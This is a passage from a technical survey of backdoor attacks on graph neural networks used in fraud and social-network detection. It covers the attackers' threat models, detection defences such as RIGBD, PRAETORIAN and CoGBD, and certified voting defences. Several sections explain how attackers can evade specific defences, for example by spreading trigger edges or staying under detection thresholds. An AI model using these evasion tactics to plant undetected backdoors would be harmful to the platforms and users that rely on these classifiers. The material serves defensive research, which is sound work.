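The attacker's control over labels is the least plausible part of the social-network scenarios. User reports can only get an account labelled malicious, so a backdoor built on false reports would have "malicious" as its target class. An attacker could use the backdoor to get a rival suspended by linking fake accounts to the rival's account. This is a real threat, but it wouldn't help a fraudster pass as an honest customer. The fraudster would need a clean-label attack, in which he runs well-behaved accounts with triggers attached and waits for the platform to label them legitimate.

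Liu and Li's scenario has a similar gap. The attacker creates fake users on a social network, and someone else later collects the public data and trains on it. Creating users adds nodes and links, but the attack also assigns the target class to the poisoned nodes. Whoever collects the data would normally get labels from a source the attacker doesn't control.

Attackers may also have trouble seeing the training data. Outsiders can often see who follows whom, but not the login times, devices and payments that a fraud detector may use as features. Even when the data is public, the attacker doesn't know which part of it the victim will collect. If the victim samples 1% of a network's users at random, an attacker who has poisoned 160 accounts (UGBA's budget on OGB-arxiv) would expect only one or two of them in the sample.

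An attacker can easily attach nodes to a chosen target if the target is his own account or if the network lets anyone follow anyone. Where both sides have to agree to a link, he has to persuade each person whose account he wants to poison, and later each victim. Transaction networks fall in between, since most people can receive a payment without agreeing to it, but each payment costs money and leaves a record.

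Partners and suppliers need fewer favourable conditions, because they own the data they poison and, in ordinary federated learning or condensation, also control its labels. Their difficulty is getting and keeping that position. Members of a banking consortium know one another and have contracts, so eight dishonest members out of 40 would amount to a conspiracy, whereas one out of five might be a single hacked company. The condensation provider is more speculative, because Wu and colleagues expect such services to appear but don't identify one already operating.

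*BackFed* (2026), a benchmark for backdoors in federated learning generally, reports that many studies rely on unrealistic threat models and that bugs in the published code for several attacks inflated their results. Lu, Hu and colleagues write in *FGLBA* that research on federated graph backdoors often just adapts attacks from centralised graph learning or from image classification. Some of the same problems may therefore have carried over to graph research.

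The experiments on all four routes use research datasets and simulate an attacker who is already in a position to poison the training. A 99% success rate therefore means the backdoor usually works once the attacker has poisoned the training. How likely an attacker is to get that far depends on sign-up rules, contracts and data checks, which none of these experiments vary.

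## Detecting and removing graph backdoors

Someone who suspects a backdoor can search the training data, probe the finished model or check each new input before trusting the prediction. The choice depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. A platform that trained on poisoned accounts still has those accounts in its database, but someone who downloaded a tampered model has only the weights and their own clean data.

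### Early searches for the trigger

The simplest search looks for a conspicuous pattern in a graph. A dense-subgraph detector flags the group of nodes with the most connections among them as a possible trigger. It found the random trigger of Zhang and colleagues in only 2% to 13% of graphs.

This failure is partly due to the data. The densest group of 13 accounts in a Twitter network is probably about as dense as the trigger, so the detector is likely to return a group of people who know each other instead of the trigger. On Bitcoin, the trigger has only three nodes, and ordinary transactions form the same shapes.

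Neural Cleanse, a detector designed for image classifiers, probes the model instead. For each class $y$, it looks for the smallest pattern $g$ that sends nearly every input to that class:

$$c_y = \min_g\ \text{size}(g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(a(G, g)) = y \ \text{ for nearly every } G$$

A backdoor reduces the number of edge changes needed to make a model predict the target class. If four classes each take about 30 edge changes to reach and a fifth takes six, the fifth is probably the attacker's target. When Xi and colleagues adapted this test to graphs, it distinguished models with a universal trigger from clean models, but not GTA's models from clean ones.

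The formula can miss a GTA backdoor because it uses one pattern $g$ for every graph, while GTA generates a new trigger for each. Suppose a model has learned six different four-edge triggers, each effective on one kind of graph. The attacker needs only four edges per graph, but a single pattern that works on all of them may need up to 24, which is close to the number needed for a class with no backdoor. The defender could search for a trigger generator instead of a fixed pattern. But a flexible generator might also find few-edge evasion attacks on clean models, so a low edge count would no longer indicate a backdoor.

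Fraud detection poses another problem because it usually has only two classes, fraudulent and legitimate. Neural Cleanse estimates the smallest trigger that would move inputs into each class, then flags a class whose trigger size is far from the median. With two classes, both sizes are equally far from the median, so neither stands out, and the defender needs clean models for comparison.

### Dropping edges at random

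RIGBD, the defence that deletes edges at random, relies on the trigger's effect on the node that carries it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* that a backdoored model is supposed to classify a node normally without its trigger, so cutting the link to the trigger should change the prediction sharply.

RIGBD, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, takes a poisoned training graph and works as follows:

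1. The defender trains a model on the graph, backdoor included.
2. He makes $K$ copies of the graph and deletes each edge in each copy with probability $\beta$.
3. He scores each labelled node by how much its predicted probabilities $p_i$ change across the copies: $s(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{KL}(p_i, p_i^k)$, where KL measures the difference between two probability distributions.
4. He flags the nodes with the highest scores and infers the target class from their labels.
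5. He trains a new model that fits the other nodes and has low confidence in the target class for the flagged ones.

In the toy fraud detector, a fraudster with two ordinary neighbours and one trigger neighbour scores +0.5. Deleting the trigger edge lowers his score to −1 and reverses the decision, while deleting an ordinary edge raises it to +1 and leaves the decision unchanged.

Testing edges one at a time would also find this trigger, but it is slow on dense graphs and fails when several edges attach the trigger to its node. If $m$ edges do so, the chance that at least one copy loses all of them is

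$$1 - (1 - \beta^m)^K$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ and 20 copies, at least one copy is almost certain to lose every trigger edge if there is one such edge, but the probability falls to 93% for three edges and 2% for ten. An attacker can therefore hide from RIGBD by attaching the trigger through many edges, although the extra edges give the defender something else to detect.

For steps 1 to 3, RIGBD uses a GNN that leaves out a node's own features. If they were included, deleting edges would give them more weight relative to the neighbours' features. For example, a node with three neighbours contributes a quarter of its own average, but half after two of those neighbours are removed. The paper proves that, without the node's own features, random deletion leaves the expected result of one layer unchanged for a clean node. This supports the design but doesn't limit how much any single prediction can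 vary.

The same paper reports a rare test of how a clean model responds to an optimised trigger. Zhang and colleagues removed all of DPGBA's triggers from the training data, trained a GCN, and attacked it with triggers at test time. The GCN assigned 34.7% of the triggered nodes to the target class on Cora and 5.4% on OGB-arxiv, compared with 14.3% and 2.5% for random guessing. So about a third of DPGBA's targets on Cora would have been misclassified without any poisoning, and most of these misclassifications look like evasion. On OGB-arxiv, nearly all of the attack's success depends on poisoning.

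This is why RIGBD does more than delete the flagged nodes and retrain. In the toy detector, deletion returns the weight $w$ to 0, but training the detector not to label the flagged accounts "legitimate" makes $w$ negative, so the trigger counts against a fraudster. If $w$ fell to $-6$, a legitimate account with two ordinary neighbours and one trigger neighbour would score −0.5, and an attacker could get honest customers blocked by linking fake accounts to them. Standard tests would miss this because they measure only how often the trigger moves nodes into the original target class.

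Three later papers tested RIGBD alongside their own defences: Feng, Ma and Dai (2025), in *Backdoor or Manipulation?*; Pan and Chen (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*; and Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 93% to 99% of the time on average in all three. With RIGBD, the average success rates over Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv were:

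| Test by | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 13.5% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Pan and Chen | 3.0% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | 68.7% | 47.0% | 79.6% |

The accuracy results also differ. On Pubmed, RIGBD barely lowered accuracy in Pan and Chen's test but lowered it by about four points in the test by Yang and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues think RIGBD is sensitive to attack strength. In one case, weakening UGBA by cutting its poisoned nodes from 40 to 10 and lowering its similarity threshold raised its success rate against RIGBD from 0.4% to 92%. They also suggest that strong attacks escape because a densely connected trigger survives the loss of a few edges. Neither explanation fits GTA on OGB-arxiv, where the attack poisoned 565 nodes and effectively attached one trigger node to each. GTA still succeeded 95% of the time against RIGBD there, compared with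 50% in the first paper's test and 0% in Pan and Chen's, which also used 565 poisoned nodes. Differences this large suggest that tuning or implementation matters as much as the method.

BA-Logic also gets past RIGBD, as described earlier, because its poisoned nodes have correct labels.

### Explaining individual predictions

RIGBD needs the poisoned training data. Explanation-based defences can check each new input instead, by asking which parts of it the prediction depends on.

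*Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* (Jiang and Li, 2022) proposed an early explanation-based defense for graph classification. The defender needs the trained model and a small set of graphs known to be clean. For each new graph, an explanation tool such as GNNExplainer ranks the edges by importance. The defender then measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls after deleting the important edges (fidelity) and after keeping only those edges (infidelity).

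Suppose a model assigns a triggered graph to the target class with probability 0.95. Without the trigger's edges, the probability might fall to 0.20, a fidelity of 0.75. With only those edges, it might be 0.93, an infidelity of 0.02. In an ordinary graph the evidence is usually more spread out, so deleting a few edges should matter less. Jiang and Li base a score on these two measures and flag any graph that scores higher than all the clean graphs. They then delete the flagged graph's most important edges and classify it again.

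This threshold has a predictable false-alarm rate. If a new clean graph resembles the $n$ clean graphs in the reference set, it has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of scoring higher than all of them, or 2% with 49 reference graphs. The rate can be much higher if ordinary graphs change over time, as payments and social networks do.

Jiang and Li also have to decide how many edges to delete. They observed that a large trigger spreads its influence over many edges with similar importance scores, whereas a small one gives a few edges very high scores. They therefore lower the cut-off for deletion when the scores are close together. They report a considerable fall in attack success on three datasets. Several triggers in one graph could defeat this defence, because the remaining triggers can still support the prediction after the defender removes one.

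*E-SAGE* adapts the idea to node classification and needs no clean reference data. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *E-SAGE*, score edges with integrated gradients. The method gives each edge a strength between 0 and 1, raises the strengths gradually from 0, and adds up each edge's effect on the prediction along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

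Here $x_i$ is the edge's actual strength, $x_i'$ is its starting strength, and $F$ is the model's output. If the highest-scoring edge exceeds a threshold, the defender deletes it and rescores the remaining edges. Rescoring matters because one malicious edge can make another look unimportant.

The threshold is higher for nodes with fewer edges, since a paper with a single citation may legitimately depend on it. The threshold is about 0.78 for a node with one edge and 0.45 for a node with ten. The defender removes at most about a quarter of a node's edges, with a minimum of one.

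UGBA's success rate fell from 80% to 6% on Cora, from 93% to 6% on Pubmed and from 98% to 0.1% on Flickr. Clean models' accuracy fell from 82.9% to 77.7% on Cora but did not fall on the other two datasets. The lower accuracy would apply to all of a platform's predictions, whether or not anyone had attacked it.

Yuan and colleagues also attached two or three UGBA triggers to a node and report that the defence still lowered the attack's success rate. But the limit on deletions can leave a trigger attached to a node with few neighbours. If a node has two ordinary neighbours and the attacker adds two trigger edges, the limit allows only one deletion, so at least one trigger remains. An attacker who knew the limit could target such nodes.

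### Influence from many nodes or a few

If a detector looks for only one sign of a trigger, attackers can design triggers without it. UGBA did this by avoiding edges between dissimilar nodes, and DPGBA did it by avoiding outliers. PRAETORIAN, which Yang and colleagues published in May 2026, instead measures influence, which a trigger needs in order to change a node's prediction. It measures both the combined influence of several nodes and unusually large effects from a few.

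To find nodes that act together, the defender trains an autoencoder to fill in missing features. He hides one node's features, reconstructs them from the surrounding nodes, and computes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}(i) = \big(1 - \cos(x_i, x_i')\big)^3, \qquad S_{\text{int}}(i) = \frac{1}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}(i)}$$

where $x_i$ contains the real features and $x_i'$ the reconstruction. A similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 8, and a similarity of 0.9 gives 1,000. The outlier detector that DPGBA evades flags nodes it reconstructs badly, whereas PRAETORIAN flags those it reconstructs suspiciously well. The nodes of a repeated trigger tend to predict one another, even if each looks normal.

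To find individually influential nodes, the defender trains an ordinary classifier on the poisoned graph, then hides each node's features in turn and measures how much the predictions for its neighbours change.

PRAETORIAN combines the two scores and passes the result along the graph's edges, so that a suspicious trigger node raises the score of the labelled node it is attached to. If the scores form two separate groups, the defender places a cut-off in the gap. The defender uses the labels of the high-scoring nodes to infer the target class, searches their surroundings for the trigger nodes, then trains a classifier on the remaining graph and penalises it for predicting the target class on the suspects.

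The results on OGB-arxiv show why it needs both scores:

| Attack success rate | No defence | Correlation only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 47.3% | 0.0% | 48.6% | 0.0% |
| GTA | 93.7% | 96.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UGBA | 99.0% | 0.2% | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| DPGBA | 92.3% | 0.0% | 92.7% | 0.0% |

Over these attacks and four datasets, PRAETORIAN reduced the average attack success rate from 85.0% to 0.55%. Average accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 69.5% for clean models. The loss was larger on Cora under GTA, where accuracy was 76.9% instead of 83.6%, but most of that loss came from the attack, since the undefended model's accuracy was 75.9%.

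Finding the poisoned nodes is not enough to stop an attack. PRAETORIAN identified 95% of the poisoned nodes and 91% of the trigger nodes on average, but when the defender only deleted the suspected nodes and retrained, the attacks still succeeded 66% of the time. Some of these successes probably come from poisoned nodes the defender missed and some from triggers that work on clean models, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

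Yang and colleagues then tried attacks designed to defeat PRAETORIAN. In one, the trigger is a single node, so there are no other trigger nodes for it to correlate with, and the attacker attaches it only to nodes that already belong to the target class. With ten poisoned nodes on Cora, PRAETORIAN found only 26% of DPGBA's triggers, and the attack still succeeded 18% of the time. But even without a defence, it succeeded only 54% of the time. With 40 poisoned nodes, the undefended success rate rose to 67%, but PRAETORIAN reduced it to 0.4% because the larger attack gave it more to detect.

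Another attack adds random noise to larger triggers and spreads them over many nodes. To succeed more than 80% of the time against the defence, it needed at least 80 poisoned nodes or a very large trigger. Either choice lowered clean accuracy by at least ten points, which the model's owner would probably notice.

In the strictest test, the attacker had a full copy of the defence to train against. Before the defence was applied, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, but accuracy had already dropped to 72%. PRAETORIAN reduced the success rate to zero. Two of the three nodes in each trigger escaped initial detection, but the defence found them through the third. Accuracy fell further, to 68%, so an attacker who only wanted to make the model worse would have partly succeeded.

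PRAETORIAN also stopped attacks with several target classes and attacks that used weak triggers in training and strong ones at test time. The tests were unusually thorough for a graph defence, but PRAETORIAN's designers ran all of them. They did not test BA-Logic, and the attacks they substituted may not represent native clean-label attacks well. With no defence, their one-node version of UGBA succeeded 92% of the time on Cora using ten correctly labelled nodes, while Zhang, Ma and Dai reported 68% for a clean-label UGBA using 100 such nodes.

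PRAETORIAN's selection rule has another weakness. To avoid acting on noise, it ignores a group of suspects unless at least five share a label, so an attacker who could plant a backdoor with four poisoned nodes would evade it. BVG's attacker might manage this, but he also had to be one of the parties training the model.

### Triggers without edges

PRAETORIAN's tests all use triggers made of added nodes. RIGBD also depends on such triggers, because it detects them by cutting edges and measuring how predictions change. SPEAR, a recent attack, instead changes a few of the node's own features, so deleting a neighbour leaves the trigger in place. It changes about 29 of Cora's 1,443 features, ten of Pubmed's 500 and five of OGB-arxiv's 128. When Pan and Chen tested RIGBD's approach on SPEAR, the poisoned nodes' predictions varied no more than those of clean nodes.

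Their own defence, CoGBD, compares each node's features $x_v$ with those of its neighbours. They call this "feature-based homophily":

$$\mathcal{H}(v) = \text{sim}\big(x_v,\ \text{AGGR}\{x_u : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\big)$$

A subgraph trigger affects the similarity between a node and its neighbours by changing the neighbours, while a feature trigger changes the node's own features. On OGB-arxiv, average similarity was 0.81 for clean nodes but only 0.09 for nodes poisoned by SPEAR. The gap was much smaller on Flickr, at 0.32 for clean nodes and 0.31 for poisoned ones.

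CoGBD therefore uses more than this single number. The defender trains an autoencoder on the poisoned graph to reconstruct each node's features and the combined features of its neighbours, $m_i$. A node's suspicion score is

$$e_i = \|x_i - \bar x_i\|^2 + \alpha\|m_i - \bar m_i\|^2 + \beta\|x_i - \bar m_i\|^2$$

where the bars mark reconstructions and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The last term is large when a node doesn't match what the autoencoder expects of its neighbourhood. The defender flags the top 3% of nodes, cuts the edges of suspected triggers and trains a classifier away from the suspects' labels. He gives uncertain suspects less weight, so that a clean node flagged by mistake does less harm. (The printed formula for these weights has a minus sign that would reverse their intended effect.)

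| SPEAR's success rate | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.3% | 92.8% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Prune | 99.6% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| Outlier detection | 99.4% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 72.6% |
| RIGBD | 62.3% | 90.0% | 100% | 96.6% |
| CoGBD | 0% | 7.3% | 0% | 0% |

Prune and outlier detection could in principle catch altered features, but they had little effect in these tests. CoGBD kept the success rates of the GTA, UGBA and DPGBA attacks below 3%, and its accuracy was within one point of the undefended model's on all four datasets.

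The Cora result is surprising if the defense used its default limit of 3%, which lets the defender flag only about 70 nodes. The subgraph attacks alter 40 nodes and add 120 more, so most of these would have gone unflagged, yet the attacks' success rates fell to zero. Training against only some of the poisoned nodes may be enough to cancel the backdoor.

Pan and Chen also state a theorem that any effective backdoor lowers the average similarity between poisoned nodes and their neighbours, but this can't be true of every attack. Suppose an account has the features (3, 0, 0) and one neighbour with (1, 2, 0), where the third feature is the odd setting from the toy detector. Their cosine similarity is 0.45. If the attacker adds a neighbour that copies the account but switches on the odd setting, (3, 0, 1), the neighbours' average becomes (2, 1, 0.5), and the similarity rises to 0.87. The model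 still receives the odd setting and can learn to respond to it.

The measurements support the claim for the four attacks tested. An attacker who knew about CoGBD could try such copies, but the main experiments don't include one. The experiments also use citation and image networks where neighbours tend to be similar, so they don't show how well CoGBD would work on graphs without homophily, where many clean nodes differ from their neighbours.

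### Do defences against evasion stop backdoors?

Many defences against evasion change how a GNN combines neighbours, so that a few malicious ones have less influence. A trigger usually consists of malicious neighbours too, and Pan and Chen tested whether the same protection works. These are average success rates over their four datasets:

| Defence | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
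| None (GCN) | 97.5% | 99.3% | 98.1% | 96.7% |
| RobustGCN | 96.7% | 92.4% | 97.9% | 94.6% |
| GNNGuard | 17.7% | 31.8% | 93.8% | 66.3% |
| Randomized smoothing | 46.3% | 38.6% | 65.2% | 88.2% |
| RIGBD | 3.0% | 6.2% | 6.0% | 87.2% |
| CoGBD | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

RobustGCN hardly helps. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over randomly altered copies of the input, gives partial protection but lowered accuracy on Cora by about seven points under GTA. GNNGuard is useful against GTA, whose triggers differ from their neighbours, but not against DPGBA.

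In tests by Yang and colleagues, GNNGuard even did better on average than three backdoor defences. Attacks succeeded 35% of the time against GNNGuard, compared with 53% against outlier detection, 55% against RIGBD and 62% against Prune. But the tests put outlier detection and Prune at a disadvantage by applying them only during training, although a defender can also use both at test time.

DPGBA's success against GNNGuard points to a difference between backdoor and evasion attacks. In Pan and Chen's test on OGB-arxiv, GNNGuard left DPGBA's success rate at 97%, while Prune, which also relies on similarity, reduced it to 0.2%. Prune compares the original features, whereas GNNGuard, as Feng and colleagues describe it, compares the vectors that the network computes from them. An evasion attacker can't influence how the network learns to compute these vectors, but a backdoor attacker can, and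 may cause it to compute similar vectors for the trigger and the node it is attached to. No experiment isolates this effect, but it would explain why a defence built into the model can fail where a simple check on the data works.

SoftMedian, another defence against evasion, favours neighbours whose features are close to the median. In the toy detector, the average of 0, 0, 0 and 1 is 1/4, but the median is 0. If the detector used the median, one trigger neighbour would have no effect at test time or during training, so $w$ would never change and the attacker could not plant the backdoor. An attacker could still succeed by adding enough trigger neighbours to shift the median.

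In tests by Feng and colleagues, SoftMedian reduced most attack success rates to between 14% and 53%, but DPGBA still succeeded 99% of the time on Flickr. The Flickr figures are suspicious because SoftMedian's clean accuracy there was exactly 40.32% under all three attacks, with no variation between runs. This would happen if the model gave every ordinary node the same label.

The same paper proposes RGMoE, a single defence against several kinds of attack. It is a mixture of experts, a set of small GNNs with a router that chooses which to use for each node. About a fifth of the experts in an ordinary 48-expert mixture resisted UGBA without special training, but the router seldom chose them. RGMoE therefore trains the experts to rely on different neighbours, so that some will ignore the trigger. It then finds nodes where the experts' predictions differ unusually strongly and retrains the router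 to reduce confidence in the original prediction for those nodes.

Against GTA, UGBA and DPGBA, RGMoE kept the success rate at or below 3.2% on all four datasets. The other attacks were harder to resist. PRBCD changes edges throughout a graph to lower overall accuracy, and TDGIA adds malicious nodes. On OGB-arxiv, accuracy was:

| | Ordinary GCN | RGMoE |
|---|---|---|
| PRBCD, 3% of edges | 48.8% | 53.6% |
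| PRBCD, 10% of edges | 34.5% | 39.9% |
| TDGIA | 58.8% | 63.3% |

Without an attack, the GCN's accuracy was 64.5% in the PRBCD experiment and 62.3% in the TDGIA experiment. RGMoE therefore recovered the accuracy lost to TDGIA, but less than a fifth of that lost when PRBCD changed 10% of the edges. On Cora, SoftMedian resisted PRBCD slightly better than RGMoE. A likely reason RGMoE defends less well against PRBCD than against backdoors is that a backdoor depends on a small trigger that some experts can ignore, while PRBCD's changes are spread across the graph and affect every expert.

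These experiments are weaker evidence about evasion than they seem, because Feng and colleagues describe PRBCD and TDGIA as altering the training graph, which makes them poisoning attacks in this setting. The results show that one design can resist both backdoors and other poisoning, but they don't measure how well it protects a cleanly trained model from changes made to the graph after training.

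### Do backdoor defences stop evasion?

The same paper tests RIGBD, Prune and outlier detection against backdoors but not against PRBCD or TDGIA, so it doesn't show whether these backdoor defences also stop evasion attacks. For some defences, the answer follows from their design. If PRAETORIAN finds no separate group of suspicious training nodes, it returns the normally trained model. So when the training data are clean and it raises no false alarm, an evasion attack succeeds just as often as it would with no defence.

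RIGBD and CoGBD also work by changing how the model trains. On clean data they may wrongly flag some nodes and produce a slightly different model, but they have no examples of a later evasion attack. A backdoor attacker has to repeat an association in the training data often enough for the model to learn it, so a defender can compare the repetitions, infer the target class and train against them. An evasion attacker may leave the defender no evidence before the attack, and each attack can look different.

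Backdoor and evasion attacks both leave something unusual in the test input, so defences that act at test time can work against both. Yuan and colleagues tested *E-SAGE* against TDGIA as a test-time attack and report that it preserved the model's accuracy. The defence deletes edges with too much influence on a prediction, whether that influence comes from poisoned training or from a weakness in a cleanly trained model. Prune and outlier detection should also help against evasion when the attacker's edges or nodes look abnormal.

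| Defence | Needs poisoned examples in the training data | Could check a downloaded model | Checks new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | No | Yes | No |
| RIGBD, PRAETORIAN, CoGBD | Yes | No | No |
| Jiang and Li | No | Yes | Yes |
| *E-SAGE* | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prune, outlier detection | No | No | Yes |

The table also shows a gap in protection against GTA in its original form, where the attacker alters the weights and the victim fine-tunes on clean data. The three training-data defences don't help because that data contains no poisoned samples, and Neural Cleanse fails against adaptive triggers. New inputs can still be checked, but the experiments with *E-SAGE* used models trained on poisoned data, so they don't show how well the method would work on a model with tampered weights.

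## What can be proved about a prediction

The defences in the previous section were tested against particular attacks, and a new attack may get past them. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction. It requires the defender to specify exactly what the attacker may alter, so it distinguishes evasion from backdoors more clearly than a success rate can.

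Let $\theta(D)$ be the weights that training produces from clean data $D$, and let $G$ be a test input. The attacker can change $D$ into $\tilde D$ and $G$ into $\tilde G$, within a budget.

| Guarantee | What must hold for every change within the budget | Attack it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time | $f_\theta(\tilde G) = f_\theta(G)$, with the weights $\theta$ fixed | Evasion |
| Training-time | $f_{\theta(\tilde D)}(G) = f_{\theta(D)}(G)$ | Poisoning without a trigger |
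| Joint | $f_{\theta(\tilde D)}(\tilde G) = f_{\theta(D)}(G)$ | Backdoor |

A clean model can have both the test-time and training-time guarantees without having the joint one. In the toy fraud detector, the trigger doesn't change the clean model's output, and poisoning alone doesn't change the scores of accounts without a trigger, but the two together get a fraudster approved.

### Voting over random samples of a graph

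Zhang and colleagues tested a certified defence against their own attack. The defence adapts randomized subsampling, an existing method for certifying predictions. A graph with $n$ nodes has $s = n(n-1)/2$ pairs of nodes. The defender keeps a random 10% of the pairs, deletes any edges between the remaining pairs, recalculates the node degrees and classifies the resulting graph. The defender repeats this 100 times and takes the majority vote.

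Suppose a trigger changes $R$ pairs and the defender keeps $z$. The chance that a random sample misses every changed pair is

$$\binom{s-R}{z} \Big/ \binom{s}{z}$$

A sample that misses them all is the same as one from the original graph, so it gets the same vote. The trigger can only affect the remaining samples. If the winning label's share of the votes on the original graph is at least $p$, the label keeps its majority as long as $p$ minus the share of affected samples is above one half. A trigger with $T$ nodes changes at most $T(T-1)/2$ pairs, which gives the condition in the paper:

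$$\binom{s - T(T-1)/2}{z} > (1.5 - p)\binom{s}{z}$$

The largest $T$ that satisfies it is the certified trigger size.

A graph with 63 nodes, about the Twitter average, has 1,953 pairs, of which the defender keeps 196. The chance of missing the trigger falls by about a tenth with each changed pair:

| Changed pairs | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sample misses them all | 90% | 73% | 59% | 53% | 48% |

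Even if every possible sample gave the same vote ($p = 1$), the chance would have to stay above 50%, so the limit is six changed pairs, or a trigger of four nodes. The default trigger on Twitter has 13 nodes and can change up to 78 pairs.

With 100 votes the guarantee is smaller still, because the defender has to estimate $p$ from the votes, and Zhang and colleagues require 99.9% confidence in the estimate. If all 100 votes agree, the defender can conclude only that $p$ is at least 0.933, which is enough to certify five changed pairs and a three-node trigger. Reaching the limit of six pairs takes about 230 unanimous votes. In their tests, using more than about ten votes hardly changed the predictions, but ten votes are too few to certify even one changed pair.

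A larger graph doesn't help much, because the limit depends almost entirely on the share of pairs that the defender keeps. He could certify against larger triggers by keeping fewer pairs. To cover a 13-node trigger in the 63-node graph, he could keep at most 16 pairs, which would contain about eight of the graph's roughly 1,000 edges. A model probably couldn't recognise a fake account from so few edges.

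Every Twitter test graph had a certified trigger size below 10% of the average graph. When the trigger was 20% the size of the average graph, the defence lowered the attack's success rate by 39 percentage points and accuracy by two. With a trigger of 30%, it lowered the success rate by less than one point. The proof therefore does not cover the 39-point reduction, which is an experimental result about one attack, like those in the previous section.

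The defence also depends on training the model on sampled graphs. Without that step, the defended clean model was 48% accurate, no better than guessing between two classes, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time. With it, accuracy was 71% and the attack succeeded 35% of the time. (That would be a fall of 47 points from the undefended 82%, and the paper does not explain the difference from 39.)

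### A guarantee for a model that may be backdoored

The proof for randomized subsampling assumes fixed weights and uses only the votes, so it holds for a backdoored model as well as a clean one. In this sense, a guarantee against evasion carries over to backdoors. But the defender has to compute the guarantee from the votes of the model in use. A certificate computed for a clean copy does not transfer, because poisoning can change the votes.

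A test-time certificate against evasion also applies to backdoor attacks, but it limits only the trigger's effect at test time, not what poisoning did to the model beforehand. It could therefore prove that a wrong answer caused by poisoning is stable. In Zhang and colleagues' control experiment, poisoning alone raised the share of untouched fake accounts that the model classified as genuine from 19% to 28%.

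The defender can use the certificate without seeing the original graph. Suppose he receives a graph that may already contain a trigger, and the votes certify its label against up to six changed pairs. If the attacker changed no more than six pairs, the original graph is within six changes of the one received, so it must get the same label.

This kind of guarantee also applies to GTA's tampered models, for which a certificate about poisoned data would not help. However, randomized subsampling covers only changes to edges, and GTA's triggers also replace node features.

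### Splitting a graph by hash

Yang and colleagues, who designed the federated attack Opt-GDBA, also propose a test-time certificate for graph classification. It covers both features and edges and uses no random sampling. The defender uses a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for that text. Hashing the nodes' index numbers, not their features, assigns each node's features and each edge to one of $T$ groups. The defender then builds $T$ subgraphs, each containing all the nodes but only its own group's edges and features, with the other features set to zero. The model classifies every subgraph, and the final prediction is decided by majority vote.

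Because each edge and each node's features belong to one group, changing one of them can alter at most one vote. If the winning label has $T_y$ votes and the runner-up $T_z$, the prediction is safe against any

$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{T_y - T_z + \mathbb{1}(y<z) - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes. The indicator accounts for ties, which go to the label with the lower number. If 24 of 30 subgraphs vote for one label and six for the other, eight changes leave at worst a 16–14 majority. Nine would produce a tie. Yang and colleagues prove that no larger bound is possible without further information about the model.

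A four-node trigger written over existing nodes makes at most ten changes, to six node pairs and four sets of features. A five-node trigger can make 15. Even a unanimous vote of 30 subgraphs is guaranteed to withstand 15 changes only if the tie rule favours the correct label, while a unanimous vote of 50 withstands them easily.

More subgraphs mean less information in each, though. On Bitcoin, the model provably classified 44% of test graphs correctly despite 13 changes when it used 30 subgraphs, and 58% when it used 50. Ordinary accuracy there was 73%. If these graphs resemble the Bitcoin graphs of Zhang and colleagues, which average about 21 edges, then many of the 50 subgraphs contain no edges. The 58% is a modest result, because a model that labeled every transaction fraudulent would be right about half the time on balanced data, and no trigger could change its answer.

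Fine-tuning the model on subgraphs raised certified accuracy on the smaller, sparser datasets (Bitcoin, MUTAG and PROTEINS) but lowered it on the larger or denser ones.

Yang and colleagues tested the defence on graphs where the Opt-GDBA attack had succeeded, and the majority vote assigned none of them to the target class. They call this a certified backdoor accuracy of zero, but it is a measurement on those graphs. Their theorem for triggered graphs only restates which label wins the vote, so it gives no bound for other triggers. The defended model also classified 100% of these graphs correctly on four two-class datasets, where any graph not assigned to the target class is automatically correct. The results on COLLAB (three classes, 96%) and RDT-M5K (five classes, 92%) are better evidence that the vote recovers the true label.

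The bound does not cover triggers attached as new nodes, such as BadImplant's. Every subgraph contains all the nodes, so a new node would appear in all of them and might affect every vote.

### Carrying the proof through training

A joint guarantee has to cover every model that the attacker's changes to the training data could produce. Retraining to check each model is impossible. QPCert (Gosch et al., 2024, revised 2025) avoids retraining by replacing the neural network with a simpler model that makes the same predictions.

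The replacement relies on the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how strongly training on one node affects the output for another:

$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\langle \nabla_\theta f_\theta(G)_i,\ \nabla_\theta f_\theta(G)_j \rangle\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(G)_i$ gives the direction to move the weights to raise node $i$'s score. If two nodes' gradients point the same way, raising one score also raises the other. These relationships shift during training in an ordinary network but stay almost constant in a very wide one (with very many units per layer), so one can calculate the outcome of training from $Q$.

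For a suitable training loss, that outcome is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that compares a test node $t$ with each labelled node:

$$p_t = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\, \alpha_i\, Q_{ti}$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of training node $i$, either +1 or −1, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight between 0 and a fixed maximum $C$. The sign of $p_t$ gives the predicted class. The attacker's changes to node features affect the prediction only through $Q$.

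QPCert then turns the bilevel problem into one that standard software can solve:

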